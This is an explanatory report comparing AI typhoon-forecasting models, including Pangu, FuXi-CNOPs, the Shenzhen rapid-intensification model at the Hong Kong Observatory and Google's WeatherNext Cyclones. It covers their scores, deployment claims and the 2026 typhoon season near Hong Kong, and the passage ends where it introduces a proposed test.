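The Observatory uses statistics and machine learning to correct its AI models for their past errors. This can improve the forecast of a storm's strength, but rapid intensification is a change in strength, and adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't alter the predicted change. Suppose a typhoon will strengthen from 30 to 50 m/s in a day, and the AI model forecasts a rise from 24 to 32. If past forecasts were 12 m/s too low on average, the corrected forecast is 36 to 44. The final wind speed is now closer to the truth, but the forecast still rises by only 8 m/s, about half of what counts as rapid intensification. A correction that grew with the forecast wind speed would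 do better, though it could only enlarge a rise that was already in the forecast.

### Saola and the use of several models

Super Typhoon Saola struck Hong Kong in 2023, a few months after the Observatory had started running Pangu, and brought storm to hurricane force winds to many parts of the city. Lai compares several models' forecasts of the wind near Hong Kong. The numerical models from Europe, the United States and Japan predicted winds reaching storm to hurricane force, while Pangu predicted only strong to gale force. On the Observatory's scale, gales end at 87 km/h and hurricane force begins at 118 km/h, so someone relying on Pangu alone would have prepared for a much milder storm.

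Leung and Ho use the same typhoon, Saola, to illustrate the AI models' strength in forecasting tracks. A forecaster could sensibly have taken Saola's track from Pangu and its winds from the numerical models, which is roughly how Lai describes the division of labour at the Observatory.

In practice, this takes more judgement because the models within each group also disagree. Forecasters consider how well each model has done in the past, how much its forecast changes between runs and how well it matches the latest observations. They also draw on their experience of similar weather and adjust for local hills and climate. Choy et al. suggest combining both kinds of model in a "grand ensemble" to make the warning service more robust.

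Super Typhoon Ragasa shows why forecasters can't assume that every AI model will underestimate a storm's intensity. *How to Interpret Computer Model Weather Forecasts?* (Leung and Ho, 2025) compares forecasts made on 15 September 2025 for the evening of 23 September. Two AI models, AIFS and FengWu, predicted that Ragasa would become fairly intense, as did ECMWF's numerical model, while other models forecast a relatively weak storm. The predicted tracks also differed, with some passing just south of Hong Kong and others heading for the coast of eastern Guangdong. The Observatory later issued the No. 10 Hurricane Signal, the city's highest, for Ragasa.

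The forecasts of an intense storm were more accurate, but a forecaster on 15 September could not have been sure of this. Predicting that a storm will be strong in eight days is also very different from predicting which day it will suddenly strengthen.

### FuXi-CNOPs

Forecasters want a range of outcomes when models disagree, or when a small error in the starting data could change a storm's predicted track. Li and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Fudan University and other institutions, have developed a new forecast ensemble based on FuXi that provides this range for typhoon tracks. Du (2026) reported it on 29 July 2026 in *Chinese researchers develop AI-driven system to improve typhoon track forecasts*.

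An ensemble needs starting conditions that differ slightly, and the choice of differences matters. Random ones mostly fade or cancel out, so the runs stay too similar. The "CNOPs" in the name are conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations, which are the small changes that make the biggest difference to the forecast. To find the first one, the team looks for the change δ that maximises

size of M(x₀ + δ) − M(x₀), with the size of δ at most ε

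where x₀ is the starting state, M is FuXi's forecast 12 hours later and ε is a limit that keeps the change small enough to be plausible. The starting changes affect wind and temperature, and the team measures their effect by the energy of the wind around the storm and its track. FuXi is a neural network, so standard software can calculate how each input number affects the result and improve δ step by step.

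The team then looks for the next most powerful change that is mathematically independent of the first, and continues until it has 15. It runs the model once with each change added to the starting state and once with it subtracted. These 30 runs and the unaltered forecast make 31 in total.

The team tested these 31 runs against the 51 runs in ECMWF's numerical ensemble, using 91 forecasts of 62 storms from 2018 to 2023. Of these storms, 35 were in the western North Pacific, with 51 of the forecasts, and 27 were in the North Atlantic. Xinhua's *AI-powered system increases accuracy in predicting typhoon tracks* (2026) incorrectly refers to all 62 as typhoons.

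FuXi-CNOPs and ECMWF's system were about equally accurate for the first 12 hours. From 24 hours to five days, the average track from FuXi-CNOPs was closer to the real one, by up to 32.33%. The difference was statistically significant from 36 hours on. Storms in ECMWF's forecasts tended to move too slowly and too far to the left, and FuXi-CNOPs largely avoided both errors. It also improved a score that compares the full range of forecast positions with the actual one by up to 29.2%.

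FuXi-CNOPs was slightly worse than ECMWF at separating places the storm would strike from places it would miss. At longer lead times, its runs were also too close together for the size of their errors, so they understated the forecast's uncertainty. Li and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the smoothing that comes from training on squared error.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the new method. The Observatory found that even without special perturbations, AI models generally forecast tracks better than numerical models, so an ensemble of FuXi runs might have beaten ECMWF's without the new method. A comparison with FuXi runs started from simpler perturbations would show how much the method adds, but the main results compare only the two complete systems.

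The starting data may have helped too. The team started from 12-hour-old forecasts to imitate real conditions, but those forecasts began from ERA5, which isn't available in real time. Comparing 31 runs with 51 also leaves out the computing needed to find the 15 perturbations.

None of the published scores measures intensity. Duan Wansuo, one of the team's leaders, told Du that the team hopes to improve intensity forecasts eventually. For now, all 31 runs are FuXi forecasts and have its flattened winds. Adding runs gives a better range of possible storm tracks, but it can't restore an eyewall that the network doesn't represent.

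### The missing forecast

For a typhoon two days from Hong Kong, AI models can therefore give forecasters good guidance on its path, while numerical models give better guidance on its winds. But numerical models don't help much with a storm like Yagi, since most runs of the Shanghai ensemble also missed its bursts of intensification.

The Shenzhen model, now in place at the Observatory, is meant for typhoons that intensify rapidly. Its satellite data cover the inner core, which a coarse grid smooths out. It gives a yes-or-no forecast of rapid intensification, which avoids the tendency to predict an average wind speed. It still depends on a global numerical model for the storm's surroundings. If that model gets the typhoon's track wrong, the Shenzhen model will be working with the wrong conditions.

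## Deployment in Hong Kong and the 2026 typhoon season

The Shenzhen model reached the Observatory around the end of May 2026. Li Qinglan said in a South China Morning Post story of 19 June, which The Star reprinted, that the model had been installed about three weeks earlier, or around 29 May. The story doesn't make clear whether she meant in Hong Kong, at the mainland's National Meteorological Center or both. According to the Chinese version of the announcement, the mainland centre got the model before the Observatory did.

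Li also said the system had provided "real-time updates on the progression of Typhoon Jangmi". Jangmi became a tropical storm on 27 May and a severe tropical storm on 30 May, and hit Japan on 3 June. If the installation date is right, most of the strengthening was over or under way when the model was installed.

Jangmi was also an easy case. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency, its winds rose from about 65 km/h when it was named to a peak of 110 km/h. That rise of 12.5 m/s took about three days and is smaller than the 15 m/s required within 24 hours. Meeting the 12-hour threshold would have required four-fifths of the rise to happen in half a day, which is very unlikely. The right forecast for Jangmi was therefore almost certainly "no" throughout. Li's comment doesn't include the model's forecast, but a correct "no" would be little evidence of its skill, and less informative than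 a false alarm.

### What SIAT and the newspapers claimed

SIAT announced the deployment on 12 June. The Chinese newspapers China Science Daily (Diao 2026, *国内首个24小时台风快速增强预报模型实现落地应用*) and Southern Metropolis Daily (Wu 2026, *用AI预报“强台风”？*) reported it the next day. The two articles share whole paragraphs, so they are best treated as one source. SIAT published an English version on 16 June, and the South China Morning Post ran its story on 19 June.

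The claims changed a little along the way:

| Date | Source | Where the model is in use | Better than what, in the Atlantic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Diao; Wu | National Meteorological Center, then the Observatory | The US National Hurricane Center's "best" forecasting system |
| 16 June | SIAT, in English | National Meteorological Center | The US centre's operational forecast system |
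| 19 June | South China Morning Post | Both | The US centre's forecasts |

All of these versions come from the phrase "best deterministic model" in the 2025 abstract, which apparently refers to HMON. The newspaper's version is still accurate, because the Shenzhen model also outscored the American centre's official forecasts. The Chinese version is harder to defend because, by a rough conversion of the scores, the centre's SHIPS index did at least as well as the Shenzhen model.

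The newspaper also wrote that the model "can solve" one of the toughest challenges in weather forecasting. SIAT claimed only more hits, fewer false alarms and better accuracy. The model has not solved the problem, since it missed about three in five events in the western North Pacific in its tests. None of the June coverage mentions that figure, so readers in Hong Kong learned how the model had performed on Atlantic hurricanes but not on typhoons.

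In the Chinese reports, Lyu Xinyan, a senior engineer at the National Meteorological Center, says the technology *will* provide an important reference for forecasting typhoon intensity in China. In SIAT's English version, it "now provides" one. The change of tense makes an expectation about a tool that had just arrived sound like a report on how it has been working.

### What "first" means

According to the Chinese announcement, the model is the first in China to reach practical use for 24-hour forecasts of rapid intensification. There may have been earlier models that were developed abroad, made other kinds of forecasts, or never reached practical use.

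The words "in the country" exclude the United States, which has had the SHIPS index since 2001, and "to reach practical use" excludes research models such as the Institute of Oceanology's. Mainland forecasters were also predicting typhoon winds a day ahead long before 2026, and if they predicted a large enough rise, they were in effect forecasting rapid intensification. Diao writes that forecasters had lacked a stable and effective "objective" method, which in meteorology means one that follows a fixed calculation rather than a forecaster's judgement.

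The National Meteorological Center's own XGBoost model also forecasts rapid intensification over 24 hours, but the announcement doesn't mention it. SIAT's claim stands if that model never went beyond testing, but needs another qualification if forecasters at the centre were already using it.

A subheading in Diao's article omits the qualifications and says the team achieved 24-hour forecasts of rapid intensification for the first time, which is wrong on any reading. The team launched 12-hour forecasts alongside the 24-hour ones, but SIAT does not claim to be first with those.

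The Chinese phrase translated as "deployment" can mean either operational use or testing in real conditions. A weather service can run a model every day and let its forecasters look at the output without giving it much weight in the official forecast, and the Hong Kong Observatory seems to be doing roughly that. Wong Wai-kin, a senior scientific officer who works on forecast development at the Observatory, told the South China Morning Post that the team would continue to use real-time data to evaluate the model. Wong gave no results and did not repeat the claim about American forecasts.

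Nothing in the story indicates that the model's forecasts appear on the public Earth Weather portal, so outsiders may be unable to check them as storms develop.

### Developers and users

Wong and Lyu spoke for the two weather services that received the model, and both co-wrote the 2025 article that introduced it. The South China Morning Post and SIAT's English statement omit this connection. Lyu's praise is therefore a developer's view as well as a user's, and Wong's more cautious comment isn't an outside assessment either. No independent meteorologist comments on the model in any of the June reports.

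The collaboration is reasonable because forecasters know which data arrive in time and which errors cause them the most trouble. A research team working alone can easily build a tool that forecasters can't run. In the United States, government researchers and forecasters similarly worked together for years to develop forecasting tools.

Li's work started from forecasters' needs. She joined SIAT in 2011 and spent long periods at the Shenzhen weather bureau, according to Diao. Her team first worked on forecasting the wind and rain that typhoons bring to Shenzhen, but found that it couldn't do this well without a good forecast of the storm's intensity, so it turned to intensity in 2013 and later to rapid intensification. Li told the South China Morning Post that the team was also working on AI forecasts of strong winds, heavy rain and storm surges.

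Co-authorship limits how much an internal evaluation can prove, because anyone at the Observatory who reports that the model works well may have helped design it. Publishing each forecast with its time would largely solve this problem, because anyone could then score the forecasts against the best track.

### From an intensity forecast to a warning signal

Neither SIAT's statements nor Wong's comments describe what a forecaster does when the model predicts rapid intensification. Presumably, the forecaster would raise the official forecast of the storm's wind for the next day, or at least warn that it could be too low.

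The later steps are better documented. The Hong Kong Observatory's bulletins include a storm's expected strength. As Super Typhoon Ragasa approached in September 2025, for example, the Observatory forecast that the storm would remain a super typhoon until it was closest to the Pearl River Estuary. For another storm that month, the Observatory said it would decide whether to issue higher signals based on the storm's intensity, the distance of its strong winds from Hong Kong and the change in local winds (China Daily, 2025).

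Intensity is thus only one of the inputs, and its importance depends on how close the storm comes. In a common approximation, the wind outside the eyewall falls off with the square root of the distance from the centre. Take an invented typhoon whose strongest winds are 30 km from the centre, and let it strengthen from 35 to 50 m/s:

| Distance from the centre | Wind before | Wind after |
|---|---|---|
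| 30 km | 126 km/h | 180 km/h |
| 80 km | 77 km/h (gale) | 110 km/h (storm force) |
| 330 km | 38 km/h (below strong) | 54 km/h (strong) |

When a typhoon is 80 km from Hong Kong, rapid intensification turns a gale in the city into a storm-force wind. At 330 km, about as far away as Yagi passed in 2024, it only brings the wind into the range of the No. 3 signal. The effect at that distance is probably even smaller, because strengthening in the inner core often does little to the outer winds at first. Hills and buildings also affect local winds.

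Kindergartens close under the Observatory's No. 3 signal and all schools close under No. 8. Airlines often act earlier. When the Observatory issued its first signal for Typhoon Noul on the evening of Friday 24 July 2026, Cathay Pacific said that delays and cancellations were highly likely and waived the charges for changing Sunday's flights. The airline was waiting for a clearer idea of the typhoon's "direction, timing and impact" before deciding on cancellations, according to *Observatory issues T1 signal at 8.40pm* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK.

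A forecast of rapid intensification would have helped with only part of that. The Observatory's forecaster named two uncertainties that evening, the storm's distance from Hong Kong and the size of its gale area, and the Shenzhen model doesn't forecast either of them.

### The season in Hong Kong

On 23 March 2026, the Observatory's director, Chan Pak-wai, said he expected four to seven tropical cyclones to affect the city that year, which is near normal, in a season starting in June or later and ending by October (China Daily, 2026). The Observatory's report on the previous year, *Tropical Cyclones in 2025* (Hong Kong Observatory, 2026), lists 14 storms that affected Hong Kong, the most since 1946, and two No. 10 signals, which equals the record from 1964.

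Forecasters also expected El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, to affect the season. On 20 June, the Observatory's former director Shun Chi-ming said that fewer storms might enter the South China Sea but super typhoons would become more likely, as Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港氣象學者提醒今年出現強颱風的機率將會增加* (2026) reported.

Three storms brought warning signals in July and August:

| Storm | Signals | In force | Strength and position |
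|---|---|---|---|
| Maysak | No. 1 | 2 July, 7:40 a.m., to 4 July, 3:20 a.m. | Passed Hainan and became a severe tropical storm in the Gulf of Tonkin |
| Noul | Nos. 1, 3, 8 and 9 | 24 July, 8:40 p.m., to 26 July, 7:10 p.m. | Severe typhoon at landfall; about 80 km from the Observatory at its closest |
| Saudel | No. 1 | From 31 August into September | Tropical depression when the signal went up; just over 200 km away on 1 September |

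Noul was by far the most serious. It formed east of the Philippines early on 23 July, crossed the Luzon Strait and came ashore at Huizhou, northeast of Hong Kong, early on 26 July. The Hong Kong Observatory issued the No. 8 signal at 10:10 p.m. on 25 July and replaced it at 1:10 a.m. the next day with the No. 9, which means gale or storm-force winds are expected to increase significantly. The No. 9 lasted six hours. Gales blew over many places, including Victoria Harbour, according to the Observatory's *The Weather of July 2026* (2026).

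Cheung (2026) reports in *Noul, third-closest typhoon to Hong Kong since 2000, causes minor damage* that Noul came within 80 km of the city, and that only Saola (40 km) and Hato and Wipha (both 60 km) have come closer this century. The harm was still limited. The government's tally in *Tropical Cyclone Noul leaves HK* (2026) lists 21 people injured, 331 reports of fallen trees, eight reports of flooding, and 246 people in temporary shelters.

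Saudel made landfall in Zhejiang, well northeast of Hong Kong, on 28 August and weakened to an area of low pressure over southern China. The remnant drifted south over the Leizhou Peninsula and Hainan, and became a tropical depression again when it reached the sea on 31 August (Hong Kong government, *August features record-breaking high temperatures*, 2026). By the next afternoon, the Observatory thought a No. 3 signal was unlikely (RTHK, *T1 to be in force at least through Wednesday morning*, 2026).

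The 2026 typhoon season was very busy, but few storms came near Hong Kong. By 6 October, 34 tropical cyclones had occurred in the western North Pacific and the South China Sea. Twelve of them formed in August, the most in any month since 1961. Only three had come within 500 km of the city, against a long-term average of about five, according to Hong Kong Commercial Daily's *天文台：本月餘下時間熱帶氣旋直接影響本港機會不大* (2026). Two more passed at a little over 500 km. From late September, an unusual high-pressure circulation between the South China Sea and the Philippines had been suppressing thunderstorms there.

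The Observatory judged that the season would still fit its March outlook overall if it ended by October. That judgment is a little generous, because three storms is fewer than the four to seven it forecast, unless the two near misses count.

As late as 2 December, Sing Tao Headline's *天氣︱天文台預告12月初異常溫暖可破紀錄* (2026) reported that an area of low pressure might approach the central and northern South China Sea the following week. The headline referred to Typhoon Rai, which reached the same waters in December 2021.

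### Which storms intensified rapidly

Of the three storms with signals, Noul is the most likely to have intensified rapidly near Hong Kong, but the Observatory's review doesn't give enough wind readings to confirm whether it did. Noul strengthened from a tropical depression, with winds of at most 62 km/h, to a severe typhoon, with winds of at least 150 km/h, in about three days. That average of at least 29 km/h a day is below every threshold, but storms seldom strengthen evenly. According to the review, Noul became a severe typhoon at about 1 a.m. on 26 July. Assuming its winds were then 150 km/h, it met the Shenzhen threshold if they had been 96 km/h or less 24 hours earlier, and the Observatory's lower reference value for the South China Sea if they had been 110 km/h or less. Both of those earlier speeds are in the severe tropical storm range.

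No source shows whether the model forecast rapid intensification at that hour, when only the No. 1 signal was in force. Such a forecast would have come about 12 hours before the No. 3 signal and 21 hours before the No. 8, in time for hospitals and port operators to plan their Saturday around a stronger storm.

Maysak probably did not intensify rapidly. It took about three days to grow from a depression to a severe tropical storm, compared with about two for an average storm by the Observatory's rule of thumb. Saudel had been a typhoon on its way to Zhejiang, but it was only a depression when the Observatory issued a signal for it.

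There were many more strong storms farther from Hong Kong. Typhoon Sinlaku reached typhoon strength on 11 April and rapidly intensified to the Japanese agency's top class a day later, about seven weeks before the model was installed. By early December, eleven later storms had reached at least the agency's "very strong" class, with 10-minute winds of about 157 km/h or more. Bavi in July and Champi in October both peaked at 215 km/h. Lee and colleagues found that four in five major storms had intensified rapidly at some point. If roughly the same share applies to these eleven storms, about nine of them intensified rapidly while the model was in place.

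### Evidence from live use

The 2026 season therefore offered plenty of opportunities to test the model live. But SIAT's statements, the June press coverage and the Observatory's reviews of July and August contain no check of its real-time forecasts, including those for Jangmi. The only evidence for that storm is Li's remark about updates. The Observatory may well have scored the forecasts internally, since Wong said the evaluation was continuing.

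One season would be enough to estimate roughly how well the model performs across the whole basin. Sampson and colleagues' sample had about 60 cases of rapid intensification a year, though some were from other oceans. If the model's true POD is 41%, as in the published tests, it would catch about 25 of 60 events, and chance could shift the measured POD by at least 12 percentage points either way. A POD of 35% in live forecasts would therefore be consistent with the tests, but 15% would clearly indicate a problem.

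With three storms within 500 km of Hong Kong in 2026, and perhaps one of them intensifying rapidly, it could take a decade or more to learn from local cases alone whether the model works near the coast. The Observatory would have to rely on results from the wider South China Sea, or run the model on older storms that the team had kept out of the training data.

Developers of other AI models have been quicker to publish results from the season. *The Month-Long Warning* (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compares forecasts from the university's long-range model with the track of Typhoon Dolphin, which formed on 27 July and reached mainland China on 9 August. Forecasts started on 13 July already showed a storm forming in the right region and heading for eastern China. This is a weak test because the developers picked one storm after the event and don't say how often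 the model predicted typhoons that never came. But the comparison includes the forecasts' starting dates and the storm's actual track, which is more than anyone has said publicly about the Shenzhen model and Jangmi.

The Observatory checked the global AI models more systematically. A similar study of the Shenzhen model would need the best track of each storm, which takes time to produce. The Observatory published its report on the 2025 storms in September 2026, so on the same schedule its report on the 2026 storms would appear in about September 2027.

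## Google's cyclone model as a comparison

In August 2026, two months after SIAT announced its model, Google published a very different approach to the same problem in *Nature*. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI model that forecasts the track, peak wind and size of tropical cyclones worldwide up to 15 days ahead. The model has no separate alarm for rapid intensification, which appears as a large enough rise in the forecast wind. The paper's authors work at Google, the US National Hurricane Center, the UK Met Office and two universities.

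### Training on weather and storms together

WeatherNext Cyclones advances its forecast six hours at a time, much like FuXi, using 84 numbers at each point of a quarter-degree grid. On its own, this method underestimates the strength of typhoons because the training data lacks their peak winds.

The developers therefore added a source that does contain the peak winds, an international archive of best tracks that covers nearly 5,000 storms over 45 years. The archive is tiny, about 10 megabytes against 20 terabytes of weather data. It is also a table, while the network produces maps, so the developers turned the table into maps:

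1. One map shows where the storms are. Its value is 1 at a storm's centre and falls off as exp(−d²/(2 × 120²)), where d is the distance in kilometres. That gives 0.61 at 120 km and 0.01 at 360 km.
2. Other maps show each storm's properties, such as its maximum wind. If a typhoon has winds of 60 m/s, every grid point within 120 km of its centre gets the value 60. Points far from any storm stay blank and don't count in training.
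3. The network learns to produce these maps along with the next snapshot of the weather.
4. In a forecast, a tracking program estimates where the storm should be after six hours, looks for the highest value within 250 km on the first map, and reads the wind at that place from the wind map.

The network doesn't receive the storm's current wind as an input, so it has to estimate the peak wind from the smoothed weather data. In effect, it learns that a storm with 45 m/s winds on the coarse grid may really have 60 m/s winds. In the tests, the team afterwards shifted each forecast to match the storm's latest observed position and wind, and phased out this correction over 48 hours.

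The storm maps seem to make a big difference. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* took winds from the ordinary weather map when it tested Google's FGN, which produces its ensemble in the same way. FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak.

It is less clear why such coarse data is enough. A smaller version with points 111 km apart also performs well, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls the reason an open research question. Part of the reason may be that a storm's surroundings reveal a lot about its strength. SHIPS, which mostly leaves out the inner core, also forecasts intensity reasonably well on average.

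### Producing 50 different forecasts

One forecast can't show how likely rapid intensification is, so WeatherNext Cyclones normally produces at least 50. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. At each step, the program draws 32 random numbers and uses them to alter settings throughout the network. The same 32 numbers apply over the whole globe, which helps wind in one place and pressure in another change together plausibly. The developers also trained four networks from different random starting points and divided the forecasts among them. The differences between the four networks show some of the uncertainty that comes from limited training data.

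The runs must also differ by the right amount. In training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and a program compares them with the actual value y:

score = (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2

Lower scores are better. The first part penalises errors, and the second gives credit when the two forecasts differ. Take the earlier example in which one storm in five gains 40 knots in a day and the others gain 10:

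| Forecasting strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both runs always give the average, 16 knots | 9.6 |
| Both runs always give the commonest outcome, 10 knots | 6.0 |
| Each run independently gives 40 knots one time in five, otherwise 10 | 4.8 |

This score favours runs that reproduce the real range of outcomes, whereas squared error favours the 16-knot average. With 50 such runs, about ten would show a gain of 40 knots, so a forecaster could put the chance of rapid intensification at 20%.

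A 15-day run takes just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and many chips can work in parallel. In 2026, Google raised the number of runs per forecast to 1,000. More runs help in estimating the chance of unlikely events, because 50 runs can't give a probability between zero and 2%.

### Track and intensity results

The team finalized the model's design using storms from 2022 and tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025. For each test year, the team retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, so no test storm was in the training data. The 2023 and 2024 tests covered the whole world, and the 2025 tests covered only the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific.

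In 2023–2024, the average of the Google model's runs was 230 km from the storm's actual position after five days, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's numerical ensemble. ECMWF's error reached 230 km after about 3.75 days, so Google's model could forecast about 30 hours further ahead with the same accuracy.

WeatherNext Cyclones' three-day wind forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, the leading US regional model, in the two American basins. Some of this lead probably comes from averaging, since Google's forecast averages many runs, which usually reduces error, while HAFS makes a single forecast. Compared with an average of several existing American intensity models, WeatherNext Cyclones was more accurate at short lead times but less accurate at long ones.

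The lead over HAFS was also smaller in the eastern North Pacific in 2025. In Cangialosi and colleagues' review of that season, Google's average error for three-day intensity forecasts there was 12.9 knots, compared with 13.8 and 12.0 for two versions of HAFS and 10.5 for the official forecast. Both versions of HAFS had smaller errors at five days. In the Atlantic, Google's model was the best single source of intensity forecasts and about as accurate as the human forecasters.

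*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Florida broadcaster Local 10, reports a similar pattern for 2026 up to 6 September. Google's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, but its intensity errors were about equal. Its forecasts also varied more from one update to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, Google's predicted track swung back and forth while the official one shifted steadily east.

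Cangialosi and James Franklin, whose figures Local 10 used, both co-wrote the *Nature* article. These checks are therefore no more independent than the Observatory's evaluation of the Shenzhen model. But Google has posted its forecasts publicly since June 2025, so outsiders can score them too.

One group that did so was Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*. They put the 2025 intensity error of Google's model at 9.0 knots in the western North Pacific, averaged over forecasts from 12 hours to seven days, and 10.2 knots worldwide. They also show two typhoons that it handled badly. It made Fung-wong about 25 knots too strong, and it missed how slowly Ragasa weakened after its peak. (The team chose these examples to illustrate a competing model.)

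### Rapid intensification and the alarm threshold

Alet and colleagues tested how well the model forecast a gain of at least 30 knots in the first 24 hours. In the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, the leading operational models had a critical success index (CSI) just below 0.3. WeatherNext Cyclones reached 0.5.

At a score of 0.5, the number of hits equals the number of misses and false alarms combined. A model could score 0.5 by catching two-thirds of the events with one-third of its alarms false. A model that scored 0.3 with the same balance between misses and false alarms would catch 46% of events, and 54% of its alarms would be false.

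The 0.5 depends on where the user sets the alarm threshold, meaning the share of runs that must show rapid intensification before the forecast counts as "yes". Here is an invented ensemble with 1,000 cases, 75 of them rapid:

| Alarm when at least this share of runs shows it | Alarms | Hits | Precision | Recall | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 21% | 20% |
| 60% | 50 | 34 | 68% | 45% | 37% |
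| 30% | 100 | 49 | 49% | 65% | 39% |
| 10% | 200 | 59 | 30% | 79% | 27% |

A precision-recall curve plots precision (1 − FAR) against recall (POD) for every threshold. Moving along the curve to a lower threshold catches more events but also produces more false alarms. A better model's curve lies closer to the corner where both precision and recall are 100%. A model that gives only a yes-or-no answer appears as a single point on the same chart.

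Google's curve was often above the points for the operational models, meaning the model gave fewer false alarms for the same share of events caught. The CSI of 0.5 appears to be the highest along the curve. Forecasters have to choose a threshold before knowing which will work best, so the score in daily use would probably be a little lower.

Allen and colleagues' results for 2025 look much less impressive. In cases of rapid intensification, the average of Google's runs was 23 knots too low, and the official forecast was about 20 knots too low. But even an unbiased average forecast will be too low if the test includes only storms that did intensify rapidly. In the five-storm example, the average forecast of 16 knots is 24 knots too low for the storm that gains 40. For a rare event, the share of runs that show it is more useful than the average.

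That share is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Alet and colleagues found that the model's probabilities for rapid intensification were generally close to calibrated. But a forecaster who gave every storm the long-term average of 7.5% would also be calibrated, so to be useful, the probabilities must also differ between storms that intensify and storms that don't.

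With calibrated probabilities, people can set their own thresholds for acting. If closing a port costs 10 million dollars and would prevent 50 million in damage, closing it is worthwhile when the chance of that damage is above 20% (10/50). For a hospital that can move equipment for a twentieth of what it would otherwise lose, the threshold is 5%. A yes-or-no alarm applies the same threshold to both, chosen by its developers.

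Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, was an early case of Google's model being used in real forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center had tested AI models with its partners before it began using them as guidance that season, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Five days before Melissa made landfall in Jamaica, the centre predicted that it would strengthen rapidly to Category 4, according to NOAA's account of the storm. Google DeepMind says its model helped with that forecast. Melissa reached Category 5, and every system that Allen and colleagues compared underestimated its peak intensity.

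### Comparison with the Shenzhen scores

Google's CSI of 50% looks far better than the Shenzhen model's 21 to 25% in the Atlantic and 31% in the western North Pacific. But the tests were very different:

| | Shenzhen model | WeatherNext Cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Basins | Atlantic and western North Pacific, scored separately | Atlantic and eastern North Pacific together |
| Years | 2016–2023 | 2023 onwards |
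| Training years | 2005–2020, which overlap with the tests | Up to the year before each test year |
| Alarm rule | Fixed, at least three votes out of four | Any threshold, with the best CSI reported |
| Competing models' CSI | 17% (Atlantic, 2016–2020) | Just below 30% |

The last row shows how much the choice of test can affect the scores. The best competing model scored 17% in one comparison, while the leading competing models scored nearly 30% in the other. The difference is probably due partly to better regional models and partly to the eastern North Pacific, where rapid intensification is more common. The Shenzhen model might also have scored higher on Google's cases.

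Case selection differs too. Alet and colleagues counted only forecast times for which every model had a forecast, and only storms that the archive classes as tropical or subtropical. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues doesn't say how they selected cases. The slightly different definitions hardly matter in the Atlantic, but the choice of best track could matter in the western North Pacific.

Google's model is probably better in the Atlantic, because it leads by a wide margin and its test was stricter about training data. The *Nature* article has no rapid intensification score for Hong Kong's waters.

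### The case for each design

A small classifier like the Shenzhen model can use information that a global model lacks. The Symmetric Ratio, for instance, describes a ring of cloud that is less than two grid boxes wide in Google's model. Satellite observations influence the weather analysis that Google's model starts from, but the grid is too coarse to keep most of the detail in the core.

Its predictors are also easy to interpret. If the Symmetric Ratio suddenly drops, a forecaster can look at the satellite image and see whether the eyewall has broken up or someone has put the storm's centre in the wrong place. Google's networks have about 180 million parameters each, and none of them corresponds to a cause that a forecaster could check, though forecasters can still look at the wind shear and moisture in the individual runs. A small model takes little computing power to retrain, so the Observatory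 could adapt one to its own 10-minute winds or to storms near the coast.

Small models can give probabilities instead of a yes-or-no answer. The SHIPS index does this, and *Improving tropical cyclone rapid intensification forecasts with satellite measurements* (2025) uses calibrated machine learning with ocean salinity data. SIAT could turn its four votes into probabilities by checking how often rapid intensification followed each vote count.

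The global ensemble's main advantage is that each run forecasts a whole storm, including its track, its peak wind and how far gales extend in each direction. A forecaster can count the runs in which gales reach Hong Kong. The ensemble therefore covers both the storm's distance and the size of its gale area, which were uncertain as Noul approached. It also forecasts well beyond 24 hours ahead, when there is still time to evacuate people. Google has released the code and the trained networks, so a weather service can run the model without paying to train it.

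### Using both

The two designs should make partly different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them. Alet and colleagues found that adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the average of American intensity models reduced the average's error by about 6%. The best mix gave Google's model 42% of the weight and the older American models the other 58%.

*AIFS-TC* describes a small model that corrects the wind forecasts of ECMWF's global model, AIFS, using boosted trees and a neural network that examines the area around the storm. In 2025, this cut AIFS's average error from 28.9 to 10.8 knots, about the same as that of Google's model. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, built the whole system in a few hours under one scientist's direction. Allen and colleagues suggest adding satellite images next, a kind of input the Shenzhen team already uses.

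A rough calculation shows how much the Shenzhen model's forecast could change Google's probability of rapid intensification. If 7.5% of cases are rapid and the Shenzhen model matches its published scores for the western North Pacific, it predicts rapid intensification in 41% of rapid cases and about 2.7% of the others. A positive forecast is therefore 15 times as likely in a rapid case. If Google's ensemble gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, a positive forecast multiplies those odds by 15, to nearly 4 to 1, or 79%. A negative forecast would lower the 20% only to about 13%, because the Shenzhen model misses most rapid cases.

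The real effect of a "yes" would be smaller than these figures, which were calculated as if the two models erred independently. Their errors are related because both models depend on similar information about the storm's surroundings. A team could measure the real effect by fitting a formula to past forecasts from both models, much as DTOPS does with wind forecasts.

### A test that would decide between them

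*TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark, covers part of what a fair comparison needs. It scored models on storms worldwide from 2023, including both yes-or-no and probability forecasts of rapid intensification. Most models had little or no skill. A version of Google's cyclone model and a corrected version of Pangu-Weather did best.

The year 2023 would be a suitable test for the Shenzhen model, which wasn't trained on that year's data. But TCBench requires five-day forecasts of track, wind and pressure, which the Shenzhen model doesn't make. TCBench also scores each model only on the storms that model forecast, so two models may be scored on different storms. Gomez and colleagues chose this because limiting the comparison to storms that every model forecast would leave too few. That would be much less of a problem with only two main models to compare.

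A test for Hong Kong could work like this:

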